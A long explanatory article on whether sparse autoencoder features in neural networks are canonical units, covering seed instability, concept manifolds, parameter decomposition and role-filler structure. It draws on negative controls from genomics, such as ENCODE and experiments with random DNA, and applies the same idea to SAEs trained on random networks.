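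They then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. They added a penalty for violating the approximate property. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over several steps. The following table shows the overlap between runs, which is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Pythia is a language model and DINOv2 an image model:

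| SAE | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| With negative strengths and penalty | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| With all three changes | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.398 means about 23 latents in common, and 0.631 means about 31. On Pythia, most of the gain came from allowing negative strengths, and adding the penalty reduced the overlap again. The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest overlap, but the strengths in its codes still differed less between runs than those of TopK.

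In a simulation with randomly chosen directions, the same version reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for TopK. The theory seems to work when the data are sparse sums of well-separated directions. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the gap remains on real activations because training is difficult. Another possible explanation is that real activations may not have this structure.

### Unstable features can be real

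Disagreement between runs is good evidence that a particular SAE's dictionary is not unique, but weaker evidence that its latents correspond to nothing in the model. In the simulation with features in a plane, SAEs failed to recover features that were there by construction. If a concept lies on a curve instead of along a single direction, different runs could approximate it with different sets of directions.

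Spare latents can also lower the agreement between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from 80 features. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but their agreement with one another was only 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 latents that fit best, while the comparison between runs uses all 160, including those with no feature left to represent.

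### Stable features can be artefacts

Agreement between runs is still informative, because training an SAE does not automatically produce stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stable latents disappeared when they used a GPT-2 with random weights.

There is also evidence that SAEs find some of the same directions after much larger changes than a new seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was at most 15 per cent.

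Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect such agreement if the vectors are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under suitable conditions, an SAE too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones. This is the best evidence so far that some latents do not depend on one particular dictionary. But the theory assumes that the vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, and embedding models may differ from the language models in the seed experiments.

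Even if every seed produced the same features, this would not show that the model uses them. Listing a network's neurons gives the same units every time, but many of those neurons are polysemantic, so a repeatable method can still divide the network into the wrong units.

SAEs can have a shared bias of this kind because every run minimises the same loss. Runs that minimise it well should all tend to learn the blue-square latent from the earlier example, whether or not the network uses it. Absorption should recur across runs for the same reason.

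Features that tend to occur together pose a similar problem. Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE can use fewer latents by merging strongly correlated features into one direction. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Every run could then merge the same features, and comparing seeds would not reveal it.

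Researchers can also create agreement between SAEs by accident if they start them from the same seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that this was the case for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the team's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

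*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) changes the training method so that separate runs learn more similar features. It groups a vision model's activations into 32,000 clusters and requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, apart from a small adjustment. On DINOv2, this raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93. Some of the improvement may come from the starting point of training. In the published code outline, each latent starts at a different cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres would begin with identical dictionaries.

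Besides making runs agree, the method improves object detection. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and tested whether single latents could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 83 per cent for ordinary SAEs. This is better evidence than the similarity score, because the researchers knew what was in the pictures. The result may not carry over to language models, where Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method and could not get competitive reconstructions.

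Microscopy provided a similar outside check on Morgan's fly crosses. SAEs that differ only in their seed have the same data, architecture and loss, so agreement between them is more like getting the same result from a repeated cross than confirming it under a microscope.

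## Concepts that lie on curves, and other proposed units

SAEs may also disagree because some concepts don't correspond to single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

Suppose the circle has radius 1, the days are evenly spaced, and a researcher tries to read off the day by projecting an activation onto one direction:

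| Day | Angle | Reading along Monday's direction | Reading along a direction 10° towards Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.96 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. The tilted direction separates all seven days, but it puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. No single direction can keep every day next to both its neighbours, because the days form a circle and a direction places them along a line. Two perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle are enough to recover the day, but any such pair works equally well.

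### Shapes in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as a person's age, and plotted the activations using principal component analysis. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it.

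They call these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for shapes that look flat up close, like a circle or the surface of a sphere. They admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observed that activations seem to lie on curved shapes with few dimensions, but whether these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition is an open question.

They tested whether the shapes affect the model's behaviour by moving activations along them. For temperature, they sorted the activations into bins, averaged each bin, and stepped in straight lines from one average to the next. At each step they added the change to the activation and recorded the model's next-word predictions. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly.

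This is good evidence that position along the curve affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the curve itself matters, because Bhalla and colleagues don't report a comparison with a path that leaves the curve, such as a straight line from the coldest average to the hottest.

### Capturing a shape or tiling it

Bhalla and colleagues then asked how an SAE could represent such shapes. They assumed that each activation is a sum of points from a few shapes, for example one point on the circle of days and one on the temperature curve. If every shape is a straight ray from zero, the assumption reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They treated it as a working model and did not claim that networks satisfy it.

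An SAE captures a shape if there is a small fixed set S of latents such that, for every point x on the shape,

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the latents in S, fᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and ε is the permitted error. S may contain at most as many latents as there are dimensions in the flat space that holds the shape. For a circle the limit is two, even though a single angle gives the position on it.

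The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of it:

| Arrangement | Latents for the whole shape | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | few | the same ones everywhere |
| Shattering | many | one or a few, which change from region to region |
| Dilution | many | overlapping groups, with several latents doing similar work |

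An SAE with one latent for each day splits the circle into seven separate latents. The sparsity penalty favours this split, as it favoured the blue-square latent, because the SAE can then represent Tuesday with one active latent instead of two perpendicular ones.

### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a shape lies in a flat space of k dimensions and the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span that space. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

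μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE reconstructs the shape with an error of at most λ, then an idealised procedure for choosing latents captures the shape with an error of at most a constant times λ.

For a circle, k = 2 and the bound is 1/3. Suppose a point is the sum of the two correct directions, each at strength 1. The idealised procedure starts by choosing the direction that overlaps most with the point. A wrong direction overlaps with each correct one by at most μ, so its overlap with the point is at most 2μ. A correct direction overlaps with itself by 1, and the other correct one can reduce this by at most μ, so its overlap with the point is at least 1 − μ. The procedure is certain to choose a correct direction if 2μ < 1 − μ, or μ < 1/3.

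Every two directions in the dictionary must therefore be more than about 70 degrees apart. This rules out a third latent in the plane of the circle, because among any three lines in a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.5. The theorem excludes the spare latents that make tiling possible. It also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right pair, so it doesn't show that training would find that pair.

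Ordinary SAEs have a further difficulty because they don't allow negative strengths. Two latents can therefore produce only the points in the wedge between their directions. Going all the way round a circle centred on the decoder's constant offset takes at least three latents, and three directions in one plane violate the bound. The idealised procedure avoids this by allowing negative strengths. Real dictionaries are also unlikely to meet the bound, since the near-duplicate latents that Zhang and Wang found would be enough to violate it.

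### Known shapes and real activations

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on simulated data, where they knew which shapes were present. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in six versions each. They placed these 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding points from several shapes, four at a time in the test data. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

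When very few of the SAEs' latents were active, unrelated shapes shared latents and each shape was split into pieces. With an intermediate number active, compact groups of latents came closest to capturing whole shapes. With many active, several latents duplicated one another and the representation became diluted.

Bhalla and colleagues measured capture by keeping only as many latents as a shape has dimensions and checking how much of the shape these could reconstruct. The score was highest with about four active latents, which is too few to capture the shapes completely. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so capturing four shapes at once would usually take about ten. The simulation is also easier than the problem SAEs were designed for, because the 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions in total and the space has 128.

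They trained five types of SAE on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Reconstructions of a shape kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, which suggests dilution. Individual latents often covered part of a shape, such as one day of the week.

Some of the latents for years responded to a decade, but others responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten instead of covering one stretch of the curve. A last-digit latent may correspond to a variable that the model uses, in which case the helix is not obviously a better unit than the digits.

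### Grouping latents by when they are active

If an SAE has tiled a shape, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, but this can fail because latents for opposite sides of a circle point in nearly opposite directions, and two latents that together capture a circle may be at right angles.

Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

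p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for the others. For two latents with h = 0 and J = −1, each outcome with exactly one of them active is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each outcome with both or neither active. A strong link of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same shape, because latents that capture a shape tend to be active together, while those that shatter it exclude one another.

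In the simulation, the groups found this way matched the known shapes. In a small test on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity using only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, separated the three concepts best. Similarity of decoder directions did not separate them.

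Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a whole SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They nevertheless call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to several things, which makes the pattern harder to see.

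### Do curves explain unstable features and weak steering?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain why features change between training runs. The geometry partly supports this, since two runs can cover the same circle with different latents. The suggestion also fits the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

Bhalla and colleagues' direct evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different types and settings. The decoder directions matched poorly across SAEs, but the relations between points on a given shape matched much better. Some of this match is unavoidable because, as they note, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. They also don't describe an experiment that changed only the seed.

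Curves are a plausible cause of some instability, but nobody has shown how much of it they cause. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to fragments of words, and there is no evidence that these lie on curves.

The second suggestion is that steering with a single latent works poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve. On the circle of days, which has radius 1, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding Monday's direction, (1, 0), gives (0.10, 0.43), which points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is only 0.45 from the centre. To reach Monday, a researcher would also have to subtract Thursday's direction.

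This example shows how steering could fail, though Bhalla and colleagues did not steer with single latents for comparison. Their experiment supports the claim that moving along a curve works, but it is still an inference that curvature explains other researchers' failures.

Treating whole shapes as units would remove the arbitrary choice between pairs of directions, but it would not settle which shapes to count. If two circles in perpendicular planes always occur together, they form a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, and a researcher could count that as one shape or two. The blue-square example raised the same problem for directions.

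### Splitting the parameters instead

Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and other researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that activations are the wrong place to look for basic units. According to Goodfire, researchers who read a model's activations still have to explain the computations that produced them.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, which Sharkey co-founded, argues that methods that examine only activations are likely to find features that describe the activations efficiently rather than the features that the model uses in its computations. A commenter replied that a method could in principle detect that a space divides into independent parts. But detecting this wouldn't show that the model treats the parts separately. A later reply concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

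*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that tools such as SAEs have a different structure from the network they are supposed to explain, so they can learn computations that the network could not perform. The researchers tested this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

Researchers trained some transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions. When each transcoder received the original model's activations as input, the best ones raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each received the output of the earlier transcoders instead, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Good copies of the layers should have worked in both conditions. This is good evidence that matching a model's output doesn't guarantee matching its computation, although most transcoders are trained instead to match each layer's activations.

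Bushnaq and colleagues therefore decompose the network's parameters, the fixed numbers that determine how it transforms activations. They write each matrix W of parameters as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the input points along v and adds that amount of u to the output. The intended unit is a mechanism, which may combine subcomponents from several matrices.

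Many such sums would give the same matrix, so the method adds further requirements. The model should need as few subcomponents as possible for each token, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave its predictions almost unchanged. Training includes a search for the combinations whose removal changes the predictions most.

An invented example shows how this discourages feature splitting. Suppose a network multiplies every input by 1. A bad decomposition has one part for input A and another for input B, each of which multiplies by 1, plus a remainder that multiplies by −1. The three parts add up to the original network, and on input A the first part alone gives the right answer. But if the search procedure removes only the remainder, the other two parts multiply A by 2, so the decomposition fails the test.

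*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the method, which tested random combinations instead of searching for harmful ones. The 2026 version decomposes a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average token needs 205.

Many have recognisable roles. For example, one pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one member of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. The pair works across several attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, so someone studying each head separately could miss it.

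They also varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number. By a somewhat different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the dictionary. This is better evidence of a natural number of parts than any SAE experiment gave.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7 per cent for subcomponents. But a match required a similarity of 0.5, and subcomponents from different runs are often less similar than that, so many of them may have had no match.

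The decomposition also only approximately meets its own requirements. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12 per cent of its training. Removing supposedly unnecessary subcomponents can badly damage its predictions if the search for harmful combinations runs long enough. A standard measure of the change in predictions, where zero means no change, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

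Nor does the method escape the uniqueness problem. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and measured how similar each unit was, on average, to its closest counterpart in another run:

| Units | Trained to match | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents, input direction v | the model's predictions | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, output direction u | the model's predictions | 0.48 |
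| Transcoders for single layers | the model's predictions | 0.44 |
| Transcoders that write to several layers | the model's predictions | 0.35 |
| Transcoders for single layers | each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoders that write to several layers | each layer's activations | 0.61 |

Subcomponents were slightly more consistent than transcoders with the same training goal, but much less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way. The training goal seems to matter more here than the choice between activations and parameters.

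Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. They think it may have a range of equally faithful ones, and they value faithfulness to the computation above agreement between seeds. That is a reasonable priority for someone who wants to predict or edit a model, but it means giving up uniqueness, one of the three conditions for canonical units. Researchers must also choose a setting that determines how readily the method merges subcomponents into mechanisms.

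### Roles and fillers

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) start from a different weakness of representing an input as a sum of features. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. They propose that networks represent pairs of a filler, such as "cats", and a role, such as "subject".

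The network doesn't need a separate, unrelated vector for every pair. It can combine a filler vector f and a role vector r with the tensor product, f ⊗ r, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The full representation is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where W and b mix the products into a vector of the right size. Let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb:

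| Sentence | Sum of fillers | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by fitting this equation to a network's activations, replacing the activations with the equation's output, and checking whether the network still gave the right answers. They had to specify the possible roles in advance.

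The method worked on small networks that rearrange lists of letters and on several larger language models. The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's representations of the input at every layer, except those of text that was the same in every example. When the roles suited the task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

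On the letter tasks, a scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than one with 21 roles based on position, so the equation's flexibility alone doesn't account for the results.

They also edited single pairs. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

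These results alone don't rule out a separate vector for each pair, such as "cats as subject", which an SAE could learn as a single latent. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting the equation. If the network represented every pair separately, the fitted pairs would give no information about the missing ones. With three pairs missing, the best strategy would be to guess the order of the three fillers, which would be right one time in six.

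The equation did better than this kind of guessing for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is direct evidence that roles and fillers combine systematically. SAE research has no equivalent test showing that a network treats "blue" and "square" as separate parts.

But more than one set of roles can fit the same network. Roles that count positions from both ends of a list can imitate roles that count only from the left, so the first scheme will fit a network that uses the second. McCoy and colleagues did not look for the simplest scheme that works. The vectors aren't unique either, since doubling every filler vector and halving every role vector leaves all the products unchanged. Several other ways of binding roles to fillers are special cases of the same equation, so we can't tell from a good fit which of them the network uses.

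McCoy and colleagues accepted these limits because they wanted to show that networks have this general kind of structure. They tested for it on tasks with roles people already know, such as subject and object. For ordinary text, researchers would also have to discover the roles, and could face the same choices about how finely to divide them.

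## Testing the methods on random DNA and random networks

Training an SAE on any set of activations produces latents, so finding them reveals little about the network. A better test is to apply the same method to material that should contain no such units, which biologists call a negative control. The biology blog post *On the importance of controls* (Sandwalk, 2020) gives the example of testing whether an enzyme breaks down sugar. A tube of sugar without the enzyme shows how much breaks down anyway. A positive control is a sample that should give a positive result, used to check that the test can detect one.

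### ENCODE's 80 per cent

After its pilot phase, ENCODE extended its methods to the whole human genome. In September 2012 its members announced that they could assign a biochemical function to 80 per cent of it, although less than 2 per cent encodes protein. According to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, they based this on 1,640 data sets and 147 cell types. They counted a stretch of DNA as having a function if it took part in at least one event involving RNA or chromatin (DNA with the proteins that package it) in at least one cell type.

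This criterion becomes easier to meet as researchers add cell types. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA has a 1 per cent chance of showing such an event in any one cell type, independently of the others. After 147 cell types, about 77 per cent of useless stretches would qualify. Yet in National Geographic's *ENCODE the rough guide to the human genome*, Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, suggested that the remaining 20 per cent of the genome might have functions too, because the body has a few thousand cell types.

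*The Case for Junk DNA* recounts that critics soon objected that ENCODE's definition of function was extremely loose. The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur, profiled in *The Vigilante* (2014), accused ENCODE of reasoning that because some functional regions are transcribed, all transcribed regions are functional. He compared its idea of a function to chewing gum stuck to a shoe. Bradley Bernstein, an ENCODE researcher, called the attack too over-the-top to deserve a response and did not answer Graur's argument.

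Scientific American's *Friction over Function* reports another objection, based on mathematical models of evolution. According to these models, at least 85 to 90 per cent of the genome can't be critical to health, because mutations arise so often that humans would have died out if most of them did serious harm. This is a strong argument against the idea that the exact sequence matters almost everywhere, but it doesn't rule out functions that survive most mutations.

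### The Random Genome Project

Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, proposed in *The ENCODE project* (2013) to put a few million bases of random synthetic DNA into a human cell and repeat ENCODE's measurements on it as a negative control. He predicted that the cell would copy the same parts of this DNA into RNA each time, and that proteins would bind to it at the same sites. If so, repeatable results would not be evidence of function, because a binding site that arose by chance binds the same proteins in every experiment.

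Ford Doolittle suggested comparing species instead. Some lungfish have about 30 times as much DNA as humans. If ENCODE's methods found far more "functional elements" in species with larger genomes, regardless of how complex the organisms were, most of those elements would probably be noise.

### Yeast transcribes almost anything

Experiments in yeast gave the result Eddy expected. In *Functional analysis of a random-sequence chromosome*, Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023) put 18,000 computer-generated random bases into yeast on a small extra chromosome. The cells copied nearly all of this DNA into RNA, in both directions, and contained about as much of that RNA as of RNA from a typical gene. Luthra, Jensen and colleagues (2024) found that yeast transcribed more than 99 per cent of the bases in DNA that had not evolved in yeast.

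This is because yeast needs only short signals to start copying DNA. *A unified model for yeast transcript definition* describes three proteins that help to start copying, two of which recognise sites with seven critical bases. A particular run of seven bases occurs by chance about once in 4⁷ = 16,384 positions. With two such proteins and two strands of DNA, a site should occur about every 4,000 bases. The proteins also tolerate some variation, so the paper estimates one site every 2,000 bases. Bacteria are no stricter. *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions* reports that about 10 per cent of random 100-base sequences work as promoters in *E. coli*.

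By ENCODE's criterion, then, nearly all of a random yeast chromosome would count as functional. But more detailed measurements distinguished it from yeast's own DNA. Copying into RNA started at many more places, the RNA broke down faster, and RNA levels varied more between repeated experiments (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the yeast's own RNA).

### A gene written backwards

Mouse cells behaved differently. Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, reversed the order of about 101,000 bases of human DNA around the gene HPRT1, so that AAGC, for example, became CGAA. This preserved the proportions of the bases and the repeats but destroyed the gene and its control sites. They put the natural and reversed versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

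In yeast, both versions had about three times as many start sites per 100,000 bases as the yeast genome. To check that these sites could produce useful RNA, the researchers inserted a gene that yeast needs to grow without the amino acid histidine. They tried four sites in each version, and the yeast grew in all eight cases.

The natural gene, which served as a positive control, worked in the mouse cells. The reversed version was silent. Across all replicates, the researchers found at most four RNA fragments from it, compared with 10 to 30 from a typical gene-free stretch of mouse DNA of similar length.

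Camellato and colleagues first suspected that the cells were actively repressing the DNA. Writing the sequence backwards turns every GC into CG, a pair that is rare in mammalian DNA and attracts repressive proteins, so they built another version with no CG pairs. The chemical mark of repression disappeared, but the cells still didn't copy the DNA into RNA. A more likely explanation is that mammalian cells need a cluster of several binding sites to start copying, which arises by chance much less often than yeast's short signals do. Camellato and colleagues also suggest that human DNA-packaging proteins hold DNA more tightly than yeast's, and that yeast has less need to repress foreign DNA because its thick cell wall keeps most of it out. They didn't test either suggestion.

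The experiment tested one sequence in one kind of cell, and other cells contain different proteins that might activate the sequence. Eddy (2024), in *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes*, objected that 100,000 bases are too few, because transcription is patchy at that scale even in natural human DNA.

The results also depend on what is measured. The Finch and Pea's *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013), a post by one of the researchers involved, describes a test of 1,300 scrambled pieces of DNA, each attached to a marker gene. Most affected the marker's activity. But a cell would not necessarily transcribe such DNA from its own chromosomes, even if the DNA can influence a neighbouring gene in this kind of test.

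### How much human transcription is background?

To cover the whole genome, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, replaced the experiment with a prediction. They used Puffin-D, a neural network trained to predict from a DNA sequence where human cells start copying it, and ran it on the human genome and several scrambled versions:

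| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites | Share of the natural number |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled within 100 bases, keeping the frequency of each pair of neighbours | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled within 100,000 bases, keeping the frequency of each pair | 17,272 | 0.8% |
| Shuffled within 100 bases, one base at a time | 8,498 | 0.4% |
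| Shuffled within 100,000 bases, one base at a time | 101 | 0.004% |

In every version, the predicted background was less than a quarter of the natural level. It varied by a factor of about 5,000, depending on how much of the natural sequence's composition the scrambling preserved, so there is no single "random genome" to compare with. *Realistic artificial DNA sequences as negative controls for computational genomics* had already warned that simple shuffling makes a poor control, partly because it destroys repeats.

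The predictions support Eddy's objection about length. In the reversed genome, clusters of start sites were about 66,000 bases apart on average, so a piece of 100,000 bases would contain one or two on average and could easily contain none.

Adey and colleagues tested Puffin-D on the reversed HPRT1 sequences, and it correctly predicted no start sites. This is a weak test, because a network that underestimated transcription in all unfamiliar DNA would also pass. They therefore call for more experiments on random DNA in human cells.

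The same laboratory has begun such an experiment, using human cells that carry about 40 per cent of the genome of thale cress, a small plant. Plant DNA isn't random, but its control signals evolved for plant cells. According to Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), the non-coding plant DNA had about 80 per cent as many start sites per 1,000 bases as non-coding human DNA. The post concludes that almost all the activity ENCODE detected is noise.

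In *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) themselves draw the more moderate conclusion that human transcription is a mixture of noise and function. They found that transcription was sparser in the plant DNA, especially for RNAs with the tail that cells add to finished messengers. The cells also spliced some of the plant RNA at sites that had arisen by chance, and the introns they removed had lengths typical of human introns. An intron of normal length is therefore poor evidence that a splice variant has a function.

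The 80 per cent and the 23 per cent are hard to compare because one is a measurement on non-coding DNA, while the other is a prediction that includes the start sites of known genes. Even if the low estimate is right, transcription above the background need not be functional, because, as Adey and colleagues point out, human mutations may favour sequences that happen to start transcription. We can't tell from this evidence what share of human transcription is noise, but it does show that transcription alone can't establish ENCODE's 80 per cent.

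### SAEs on random networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a similar control for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained models with three randomised kinds:

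- models with their original starting weights, before any training
- trained models with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each matrix kept its mean and variance
- the same, except that the models kept their learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

The study also included a noise control, in which a trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the same word had no consistent effect on the activations.

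They scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. The score was the probability that it would rate a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, which would be 0.5 if it guessed at random.

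For the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The interpretability score distinguished trained from randomised models better when the models were small. It was lower for randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model than for the trained version, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained from random models with a single layer.

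High scores on a random network are less strange than they seem. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with strengths z, so that x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay the same, so they are just as sparse. If one entry of z was active only on the word "the", an SAE trained on the output could learn a latent that is active only on "the". Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps can preserve sparse structure and may even add to it. They leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

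The latents did differ in ways that the score missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token i. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't enough to show that a model learned something. A latent with both a high score and high entropy is better evidence.

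The descriptions can also contain information that the score leaves out. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of latents and asked it which latents recur across training runs, and it was right 88 per cent of the time.

### Known features and unreliable benchmarks

Simulations with known features serve as positive controls. Heap and colleagues generated sparse data from known directions and measured how closely the best-matching latent resembled each direction. With enough latents and a well-chosen sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly. SAEs did worse in the earlier simulations with parent and child features and with features in a plane.

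Researchers can also use known features to check the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. SAEBench's interpretability score is the share of new texts for which a language model, given a description of a latent, correctly predicts whether the latent is active (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). Other tests measure how useful the latents are for recognising or removing a concept.

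Chanin checked how much a score changes when researchers repeat the test on the same SAE with a new seed, whether scores rise with the true quality of artificial SAEs, and whether they distinguish SAEs from different stages of training. Two tests failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends abandoning them. One is Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing a concept's latents affects that concept and not others. The other is Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. The most reliable test trains classifiers on a few latents at a time, but even it had trouble separating variants of the same SAE design. Small differences between published scores are therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

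### What a failed control shows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of latents pass an interpretability test in a trained network and 60 per cent pass in a random one. A researcher receives a latent from one of the two networks, chosen by coin toss. If the latent passes, the probability that it came from the trained network rises from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the random network's latents had passed, the probability would rise to about 88 per cent.

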